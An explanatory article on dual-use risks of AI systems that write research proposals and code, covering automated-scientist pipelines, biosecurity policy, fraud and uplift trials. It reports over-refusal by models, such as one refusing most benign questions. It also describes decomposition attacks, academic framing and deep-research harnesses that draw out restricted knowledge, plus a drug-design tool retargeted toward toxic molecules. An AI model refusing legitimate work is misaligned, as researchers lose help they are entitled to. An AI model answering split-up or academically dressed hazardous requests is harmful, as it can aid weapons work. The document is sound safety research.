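# Dual-use risks and human oversight of AI systems that generate research proposals and code

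## AI systems that write research proposals and code, and the meaning of dual use

An AI research assistant is an AI system that produces research proposals, code, analyses or papers, with or without a person directing each step. Some assistants handle one task, such as suggesting hypotheses for a biologist to test. Others turn a broad topic into a finished manuscript. The abilities that make them useful to scientists could also help someone who wants to fake results or cause serious harm. Even when the user is honest, an assistant can still write faulty code or repeat a false claim from the literature. Many developers therefore ask that people supervise these systems.

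Each system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. By repeating this prediction, it can write an essay or a computer program, but on its own it only produces text. An agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running code or searching databases. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, along with a memory and a sequence of steps. When the model writes a program, the harness runs it and feeds the output or error message back to the model, which tries again. As a safeguard, developers can train the model to refuse a request or leave a dangerous tool out of the harness, but anyone with a copy of the model can write a new harness for it.

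### From an idea to a paper

The AI Scientist is a convenient example because its developers have published the code and the prompts. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. They released a first version in August 2024, and *Nature* published the work in March 2026, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). The system does research only in machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer. The first version had to start from a small working program written by people, but the current one needs only a broad topic.

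The system begins by writing short proposals, each structured roughly like a paper's abstract, with a problem, a method and an expected result. In the first version, the model also scored its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, but not for potential harm. The model then searches academic databases, and ideas that overlap heavily with existing work are discarded. The first version allowed up to ten rounds of searching per idea.

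The system then writes code and runs experiments, which the current version organises as a tree search. Each node holds one experiment script, with its plan, results and any error message. A language model writes the plan and the script, and the harness immediately runs the script. If the script crashes, the harness marks the node as buggy. If it runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the plots; a missing legend or misleading axis also makes the node buggy. The harness then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, it picks the working node that a language model ranks as most promising to improve.

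This search has four rounds: a first prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see how much each contributes. The best node of one round becomes the root of the next. So the system keeps a node if its script runs, its plots look right and a model ranks it highly, but meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee that the experiment measures what the proposal described.

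A model drafts the paper from a condensed log of the experiments, and the draft then goes through several rounds of revision. The whole run takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours.

The automated reviewer comes last. It is an AI system that scores a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. It produces five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and merges them into one decision. Sakana AI reports a balanced accuracy of 69% against real decisions at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so tossing a coin would score 50%. The matching figure for people is 66%, but it comes from a different set of papers, NeurIPS submissions that two committees both judged as an experiment. The automated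 reviewer is about as good as people at this task, though people often disagree with each other on it.

One manuscript from Sakana AI's system passed peer review at an ICLR workshop in 2025. The company lists the system's remaining problems as underdeveloped ideas, weak methodological rigour, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures.

The strongest systems at the end of 2026 do much more. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents from Google that takes a research problem, sets up the best existing methods for comparison, forms hypotheses and runs the whole study without human intervention. It beat the best human-designed method on 86 of 107 problems from recent leading publications, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. Automated reviewers rated its papers above the average of papers accepted by ICLR and NeurIPS, and an audit by Nam and colleagues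 found that all 1,814 of its references exist. This work is all in silico, meaning it is done only on a computer. Some systems also work in the wet lab, with physical materials. In a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an updated robot called Eve identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

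### Dual use

Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve legitimate ends but can also be used to cause serious harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a standard example: the knowledge needed to engineer a gene therapy overlaps with the knowledge needed to engineer a pathogen. Calling knowledge dual-use is not a judgment of the people who hold it, nearly all of whom use it well.

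American policy on the life sciences did much to shape the present meaning of "dual use". Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) trace the history of that policy in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. In 2004 the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. It set out the risks of "dual use" research in the life sciences and recommended a review of "experiments of concern". A federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, then helped turn the idea into an official label, "dual use research of concern".

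The US government adopted a policy on "dual use research of concern" in 2012. The term covers life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" narrows the definition considerably, since almost any biology could contribute to harm indirectly. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own oversight duties, and guidance in 2017 dealt with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In 2025, President Trump rescinded a broader 2024 policy through an executive order that called for its revision or replacement.

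Dual-use research is hard to identify, even for the people whose job is to apply the policies. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the 2024 policy, and participants complained that they could not tell which research it covered. The policies also applied only to federally funded research, so they did not cover someone at home who asks an AI system for a research plan and has no funder or biosafety officer.

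Besides policy, the need for expertise limited dangerous work in biology and chemistry, which used to require years of training, including unwritten hands-on skill known as tacit knowledge. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* counts this need for expertise among the main historical safeguards. Whether AI research assistants weaken it is a separate question from whether they can supply dangerous facts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) focuses mainly on the concern that a single system could connect stages of research that used to need several kinds of specialist, because it can search the literature, generate designs, plan and troubleshoot experiments, and control laboratory equipment.

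### Misuse, accident and honest error

Harm from these systems can come about in different ways, and the differences decide which safeguards have any chance of working.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system for harm or fraud. For example, a researcher misuses an assistant by having it generate papers just to pad a publication list. Sakana AI lists inflated credentials among the dangers of its own system.

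In an accident, nobody intends the harm. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the preprint on the first version, describes a hypothetical case in which a system with access to a robotic laboratory, told only to find new and interesting biological materials, might make something dangerous before anyone could intervene. The outcome could be as bad as an attack, but checking the user's motives would reveal no intent to cause harm.

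Honest error is a more ordinary danger. If a coding agent makes a mistake in an analysis and the scientist trusts the code without fully validating it, the scientist may publish a false result in good faith. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes this danger and the opposite one, in which scientists trust the tools so little that they hold back sound work.

Vetting users helps prevent misuse but does little to prevent accidents, for which limiting what the system can access is more useful. A person or an automated tool has to check the work to catch honest errors.

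### What developers warn about

Many AI papers now include a short ethics statement about what could go wrong with the authors' own system. The statements in four 2026 papers on systems that generate or judge research ideas describe similar risks.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (*TIGER*, 2026) built an idea generator that learns one researcher's taste. Two doctoral researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas. For each rater, the team trained a model to predict the ratings, then used its predictions as the reward for training a small generator. The team warns that the same method could tailor idea generation to malicious objectives, and wants people to assess possible harms before anyone pursues or shares the ideas.

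Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models on machine-learning papers from 2024 and scored each proposal by its similarity to the closest-matching paper from 2025. They identify a dual-use risk that a model that drafts plausible research plans could speed up harmful or unethical research. They say any deployment should include human oversight and field-specific safety checks. They also acknowledge that their score favours mainstream and incremental work, because the big conferences mostly publish such work.

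*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system rewarded for proposals that depart from earlier work while staying feasible and relevant. The paper lists two risks, proposals that sound plausible but are wrong and low-quality scientific content at scale. To address them, it recommends disclosure, independent verification of claims and citations, and human oversight before ideas are used.

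Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as a measure of merit. They trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair drew more citations, then trained an idea generator to produce ideas that the judge scores highly. They acknowledge that citations may encode biases across fields and topics, which they tried to reduce by pairing papers from the same field and period, and that such generators could assist academic misconduct. Kargupta and colleagues have since used the judge to estimate the impact of their own system's proposals, so any bias it learned from citation counts carried over to those estimates.

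None of the four statements cites a case of misuse or estimates how likely one is. Wang and colleagues note that they kept to mainstream machine learning and avoided inherently hazardous fields. The statements are best read as informed worry, but they also imply an argument, which is easier to examine if its premises are listed separately.

1. AI research assistants lower the cost of research, including harmful research.
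2. They cannot judge the intent of the person who uses them.
3. Their proposals, code and papers can be wrong, or skewed by the data behind them.
4. People can catch harmful plans and mistakes if they check the output in time.

The conclusion is that people should check what these systems produce before anyone pursues it or spreads it.

Premise 1 is a comparison between research done with AI and research done without it, but much of the evidence people offer for it makes no such comparison. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the finding that general-purpose AI can give detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons. That is worrying, but it makes harmful research easier only if the user could not have got as far with a search engine and a library. There is more direct evidence that AI makes research in general easier.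 Wang and colleagues gave two generated proposals to a coding agent, which turned them into working methods with minor human help, and one of the methods raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%. However, both projects were done entirely on computers, so they show little about work that needs manual skill.

For premise 2 there is some unusually concrete evidence in the formula that Gu and colleagues used as a reward:

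$$R = s - \sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i$$

Here $s$ is the predicted rating, and the seven terms $p_i$ are penalties for misstating earlier work, lack of novelty, feasibility, significance or coherence, bad format, and excess length. None of them measures harm, so a dangerous proposal that is new, feasible and clearly written can score highly. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) presents a method with a related problem. The method searches for combinations of ideas that researchers are unlikely to think of, but the paper notes in its ethics section that it cannot distinguish these from combinations that researchers avoid for safety reasons. In a dual-use field, it might suggest the combinations they avoid.

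But premise 2 claims more than this. Although a quality score ignores harm, another component could detect it. A developer can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or outputs and blocks those in restricted areas. However, a classifier cannot determine the purpose of a request from its wording alone, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might type the same words.

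Premise 3 has the best support, much of it from the developers themselves. When Kargupta and colleagues examined sample proposals on AI and video lectures, they found that one variant of their own system had produced quantitative claims that nobody could verify. Better systems make fewer crude mistakes, as the reference audit of ScientistTwo suggests. Skew is harder to remove, because even a real, accurately cited reference can come from a literature in which the failed experiments are missing. One source of skew is publication bias, in which positive results are published more often than null or negative ones. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems could make this bias damage science much faster, because they can generate and evaluate thousands of hypotheses before any correction arrives. The paper presents this as a forecast and states that current systems have not produced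 every failure it describes.

People do catch errors in these systems' work. Before the developers of *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a newer system built on coding agents, sent one of its papers out for review, they checked the implementation, results, claims and references by hand, and corrected unsupported claims and incomplete attribution. In the tests reported in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), outputs were best when people stepped in at a few critical decisions, and worse under full automation. In both cases, motivated experts were checking a small amount of work in their own field. According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, the bottleneck with coding agents seems to be moving from writing code to verifying it, and a person who must check a hundred papers will not check each one as carefully as those developers checked theirs.

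The user is the natural person to check an AI system's output for honest errors. But the user's review does not protect against deliberate misuse, however much time and expertise the user has, because a user who intends harm will approve a harmful plan. In that case, oversight can work only if it belongs to someone else, such as the company that runs the model, the laboratory or supplier that receives the order, or the journal that receives the paper.

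## Ways a research assistant can be misused

Outsiders trying to stop misuse need to look for different signs depending on its type. A plan for a weapon might be visible in a user's prompts, while a fake paper might look suspicious only once it reaches a journal. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin et al., 2025) classifies the dangers by the user's intent, the scientific domain, and the part of the world affected.

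A user can intend harm, or a legitimate task can cause it unintentionally. The risks fall into six domains: chemical, biological, radiological, physical (robots and other machinery), informational, and emerging technology. They can affect the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy. For example, a chemist's AI system that accidentally produces a toxic gas poses an unintended chemical risk to human health. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A misinformation campaign about a specific chemical, for instance, is both informational and chemical.

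Knowing the domain helps choose which experts to consult, and knowing the affected environment helps identify who could get hurt. Only intent separates misuse from accident, but it is the hardest of the three to observe. The classification also describes possible harms without estimating how often they happen.

Another limit is that it considers only the user's intent, when the person who means harm may be someone else. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) distinguishes reliability, safety and security, which roughly match honest error, accident and misuse. Its security threats include outsiders who plant false information in a model's training data. It cites a study in which medical misinformation making up 0.001% of a dataset could lead a model to produce harmful content, though the model still passed standard medical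 exams. A doctor who trusted that model would be making an honest error caused by someone else's misuse.

### Harmful aims in harmless requests

A malicious user can state a harmful goal outright or use what Tang and colleagues call a "divide and conquer" approach, requesting a series of innocuous tasks whose results are harmful when combined. This can work because large research projects consist of tasks common to many other projects, such as summarising a literature, comparing equipment or fixing an analysis script. A reviewer who sees one task at a time may have no reason to object to any of them.

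Attackers are easier to identify when their requests are considered together, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and an attacker is ten times as likely as anyone else to make a certain request. Only about one in 10,000 of the people who make it is an attacker, so refusing them all would turn away roughly 10,000 honest users for each attacker. Now suppose one person makes five different requests of this kind. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that this person is an attacker rise by a factor of $10^5$, which makes the probability about one half. Real requests are not independent, since an honest vaccine project also produces a cluster of them. The true probability would therefore be lower, but the full set is still far more informative than any one request.

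An agent can also cause harm that nobody planned. The harness splits a job into steps, and Tang and colleagues point out that each step can be benign while the sequence is harmful in a particular context. They therefore want safeguards to cover an agent's behaviour as well as its final output.

A scientific tone can also hide a harmful aim. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models and found that nearly all did well on basic content safety, but that the risks were much higher in scientific work. Several models became far more likely to reveal restricted knowledge when a harmful request looked like academic inquiry. The team attributes this to existing defences, which mostly react to surface wording and are poor at detecting the purpose behind it.

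Safeguards can also err by blocking good research because it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A rule against helping with toxins or pathogens would have blocked both kinds of work.

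A reviewer trying to tell such projects from an attack would want to know who is asking, where they work, what the laboratory is equipped to contain and who approved the project. A user can claim anything about these details, and the assistant usually has no way to check.

### Planning hazardous research

In biology and chemistry, an assistant could help a malicious user find relevant papers, choose an approach and work out why an experiment failed. Specialised models trained on biological data can also predict results that used to require laboratory work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that a model able to design antibodies against influenza could also help a malicious user make a virus better at infecting cells.

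Malicious users could include experts working for a state as well as amateurs. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence community that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state programme would already have scientists and laboratories, so it might use an assistant to speed up design or troubleshooting, whereas an amateur would need help with almost everything.

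The best-known demonstration of misuse in chemistry is older than today's research assistants. In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the 2022 commentary in which Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues describe what happened next and admit that they had never thought about such misuse before.

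The company's software designed new molecules by rewarding predicted benefit and penalising predicted toxicity. For the talk, the team changed it to reward both. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

The team stopped there, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They left key details out of the publication, and in later slides Ekins still asked whether they should have done the work at all. Urbina also said the process was no different from the company's normal work, so an observer would have had trouble spotting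 the change of purpose.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, argues that the case proved how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, but not that the molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory often proved impossible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology would readily help someone build a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. These views are compatible, because a long list of candidates saves time only for someone who can make and test them.

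Cyber security has no such gap between design and production. An attack on a computer system is a program, so an agent that can write and run code could find a flaw, test it and exploit it without a laboratory. Defenders do much of the same work because they have to find flaws to fix them. The main difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which cannot be determined from the code. Laboratories could also be targets. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that attackers could use an agent to overload shared research computers or send faulty commands to robotic equipment.

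### Scoring the harm in an answer

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure how much harmful help AI systems give with science. It has 2,400 hazardous questions in twelve disciplines, including chemistry, biology, psychology, economics and law. The team started with official lists of controlled substances and records of real incidents, used language models to generate questions about different stages of misuse, and had people inspect every question. Another 600 questions use the same alarming vocabulary for a benign purpose, such as emergency treatment.

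The harm score for each answer is

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

Here $H$ is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. $R$ is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it answers. $E$ (executability, from 1 to 4) measures whether the answer has enough correct detail for someone to act on it. $N$ (net-new risk, from 1 to 4) measures how hard it would be to get the same information elsewhere. An AI judge rates $E$ against a checklist of what a workable answer would need. To rate $N$, it extracts the answer's technical claims, searches for them online, and considers how hard it would be to combine them.

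To check the judge, three doctoral candidates in the relevant field independently rated each of 173 answers, which took them nearly an hour and a half per answer. Li and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best version of the judge reached 0.774 against the experts, while the best earlier method reached 0.407. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.571 when they gave a single overall rating for harm, but 0.848 when they rated $E$ and $N$ separately and the formula combined them. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the formula includes the same severity rating for everyone. But the experts also agreed well on $E$ and $N$ alone, at 0.820 and 0.775.

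Li and colleagues then tested 31 systems. Deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write up what they find, had an average harm score of 1.504, compared with 1.137 for ordinary language models. That is a rise of 32.3%. Some comparisons between related systems are more informative than the averages:

| System | Hazardous questions refused | Mean score, all questions | Mean score, answered questions |
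|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 0.597 | 3.372 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.0% | 1.601 | 2.931 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 1.331 | 2.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1 in WebThinker | 12.1% | 2.520 | 2.869 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.0% | 0.968 | 2.329 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 63.1% | 1.856 | 3.010 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.9% | 0.976 | 2.798 |
| Qwen3.5-35B in DeerFlow | 52.5% | 0.662 | 1.427 |

WebThinker and DeerFlow are open-source harnesses for deep research. Agents using o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for harmfulness than the ordinary models because they refused less often, but their answers were no more harmful. Across all the published results, the average score on answered questions is about 2.51 for the deep-research agents and 2.55 for the ordinary models, so the agents' higher overall score comes from answering more often. Gemini is the exception, with clearly more harmful answers from the agent. Qwen3.5-35B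 scored lower in DeerFlow, but that set-up also refused 88.3% of the benign questions, so it was hardly usable.

The figures for Gemini Deep Research are inconsistent, though. A system that refuses 63.1% of questions and averages 3.010 on the rest should score about 1.11 overall, not 1.856. If the overall score is wrong, the average for deep-research agents drops to about 1.42 and the rise to about 25%, but if the refusal rate is wrong, the rise remains 32.3%. There is a rise either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

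One plausible reason that tools and extra steps make a system more willing to answer is that the harness splits a hazardous question into a series of searches and summaries. The model may see little wrong with any of them, even if it would have refused the original question. Tools and extra steps can also make the answers more dangerous. A search can supply facts that the model never learned, which is how Li and colleagues explain the Gemini result, and a system working over many steps can combine scattered facts into a plan. The benchmark compares whole systems, so it can't show how much search and planning each contribute. Measuring that would require switching off the search tool while leaving the planning steps in place, and vice versa.

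Many systems did badly on the benign questions, which test the problem that captopril illustrates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the benign questions but only 54.5% of the hazardous ones, so its refusals apparently depended more on a question's vocabulary than on its purpose.

A harmful score on the benchmark does not show that an answer would cause harm in the world, because nobody followed the answers to see if they worked. The formula may also overstate the danger. Li and colleagues argue that an answer must be both executable and new to add to the threat, but the formula adds the two ratings together, so a high rating on one can make up for a low rating on the other. A fully executable answer to the most severe kind of question would score $5 \times (4+1)/8 = 3.125$ even if everything in it were common knowledge. The deep-research agents averaged only about 1.8 for net-new risk,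 on a scale where 1 means common knowledge and 2 means easy to find online, so by the benchmark's own measure their typical answer mostly saved the user some searching.

This objection holds for the typical answer, but an attacker needs only one good answer. An average can hide a few answers that were both workable and hard to find. The benchmark is most useful for comparing systems and finding weak spots. Measuring how much further a malicious user would get requires trials with human participants.

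### Fraud

Research fraud requires no dangerous knowledge, and the requests behind it can look normal. Honest and dishonest researchers both ask an assistant to analyse a dataset and draft a paper. The dishonesty often comes later, when the user lies about where the data came from, who did the work or whether anyone checked it.

Research fraud was already growing before AI research assistants arrived. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake papers. Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*, reports that the share of cancer papers with signs of coming from a mill rose from about one in a hundred in the early 2000s to nearly one in six by 2022. Lacsina, in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, describes a screening tool that flagged 250,000 cancer studies for similar signs. A flag is a reason to investigate,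 not proof of fraud, so these figures may well include honest papers. The figures also show that fraud can be mass-produced without assistants that can run a whole study.

*AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) argues that AI has made competent-looking text almost effortless to produce for authors and reviewers alike, and cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at recent AI conferences. A paper mill can therefore produce more papers while the reviewers who should catch them rely on AI for part of the reading. *BadScientist* (2025) tested this combination and found that AI reviewers were barely better than chance at detecting convincing but unsound papers written by an AI agent.

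A manuscript generated by Sakana AI's system passed peer review at a workshop, which gives some idea of what a dishonest author could already do in 2025. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team picked three of the system's manuscripts and submitted them with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. The other two manuscripts failed, and the team withdrew the successful one, as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. But someone who only wants a longer publication list can submit to the easiest venues without disclosing the use of AI.

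AI-generated papers and manipulated citations can both be used to pad a researcher's credentials. *Project Rachel* (2025) describes an invented scholar, Rachel So, with a list of AI-generated papers. The project was open about this, but a fraudster could build the same kind of record under a real name. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles, in which suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers. Such citations can mislead hiring committees, and an AI model that learns scientific merit from citation counts may learn to value papers that a mill has promoted.

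Tang and colleagues cite research showing that malicious medical papers written by language models could corrupt knowledge graphs, the databases of linked facts that medical software relies on. They classify this as an informational risk that can end up harming patients.

Taking ideas without credit is the hardest kind of fraud to define when an assistant is involved. Yamada and colleagues list it among the dangers of their system. An assistant builds its proposals from what it has read, and its novelty check catches only the overlaps its searches find, so an old idea in new words may get through. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of an early version of the system, found that many of its ideas were not truly novel.

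If an assistant's output copies an existing source, whether submitting it counts as misuse depends on the user. Someone who recognises the source and hides it commits fraud, while someone who searches carefully and misses it makes an honest error. Many users won't look for a source at all. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces breaches of research integrity to deliberate misconduct or to a failure to take due care, and not looking is a failure of care. For a single paper, that is closer to error than to misuse. But a person who submits a hundred papers without reading them must expect some to be wrong or unoriginal, and such carelessness is hard to distinguish from fraud.

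## How much extra ability a malicious user gains

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the resources otherwise available, usually the internet. To measure it, researchers give the same task to two similar groups of people and let only one group use AI. The other is called the control group.

The result depends partly on what the control group may use instead. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, chose the internet because it is the alternative people can reach most easily. In its early trials, participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon, some with basic internet resources and some with Claude as well. But search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group that searches freely is also using AI. Researchers can block those answers or use an older baseline. Anthropic chose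 an older baseline, the tools of 2023, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

A common measure of uplift is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest laboratory trial so far. In it, 4 of 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 without it:

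$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{4/77}{5/76} = \frac{0.0519}{0.0658} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference, so on these counts the people with AI did slightly worse. But the counts are so small that the ratio would have been 1.18 if two more people in the AI group had finished.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks, they worked on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapies use as a carrier.

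Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The team gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to an AI group or a control group. Both groups could use the internet, and everyone first took the same four-hour course on using language models. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group. Neither group could message anyone for help. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

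The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the control group, a difference well within the range of chance. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

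The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI did not help, and much stronger evidence that the sequence was hard for everyone, since only 9 of the 153 people finished it.

Because so few people had succeeded, the team fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model lets AI have a different effect on each task but pulls the estimates towards their average, and it allows for some people being more skilled than others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. AI most likely gives a modest benefit, but quite possibly gives none, and is unlikely to triple the success rate. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one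 planned in advance.

AI helped more clearly with partial progress. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The team also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in the DNA assembly, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed it. Partial progress matters when judging the threat because the trial stopped after eight weeks, and an attacker could continue for longer.

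### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table shows their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. The last column divides one median by the other, so it only roughly indicates the uplift they expected.

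| | Internet only | With AI | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. But the virologists were the most accurate on the ratio. They greatly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory but expected AI to make relatively little difference.

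The survey also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They thus expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. These numbers are only informed opinion, and the middle half of the first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

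### Similar models, tested on a screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding or design task each, with or without AI.

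AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a ratio of odds is always further from 1 than the matching risk ratio. With the rounded rates, the two come to

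$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95} \approx 3.9 \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{0.17}{0.05} = 3.4$$

The fair comparison with Active Site's 0.79 and 1.4 is therefore about 3.4, which is still a large effect.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts scored 0.222. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without it, while experts scored 0.310. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores are weak evidence of what an expert could do with AI and more time. The AI group used models with their ordinary safeguards, yet 89.6% of the novices gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

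The only benchmark without any uplift was a long virology task, on which the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it. If they are right, AI helped with the other tasks largely by finding the relevant knowledge. The result is weak evidence for this, because the team accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to answer.

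### Why the laboratory results were weaker

The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the gap between their results must come mostly from the tasks and the people. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, since someone can know every step of a method and still contaminate a dish of cells. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. It makes sense that people learn a hand movement better from a video than from text.

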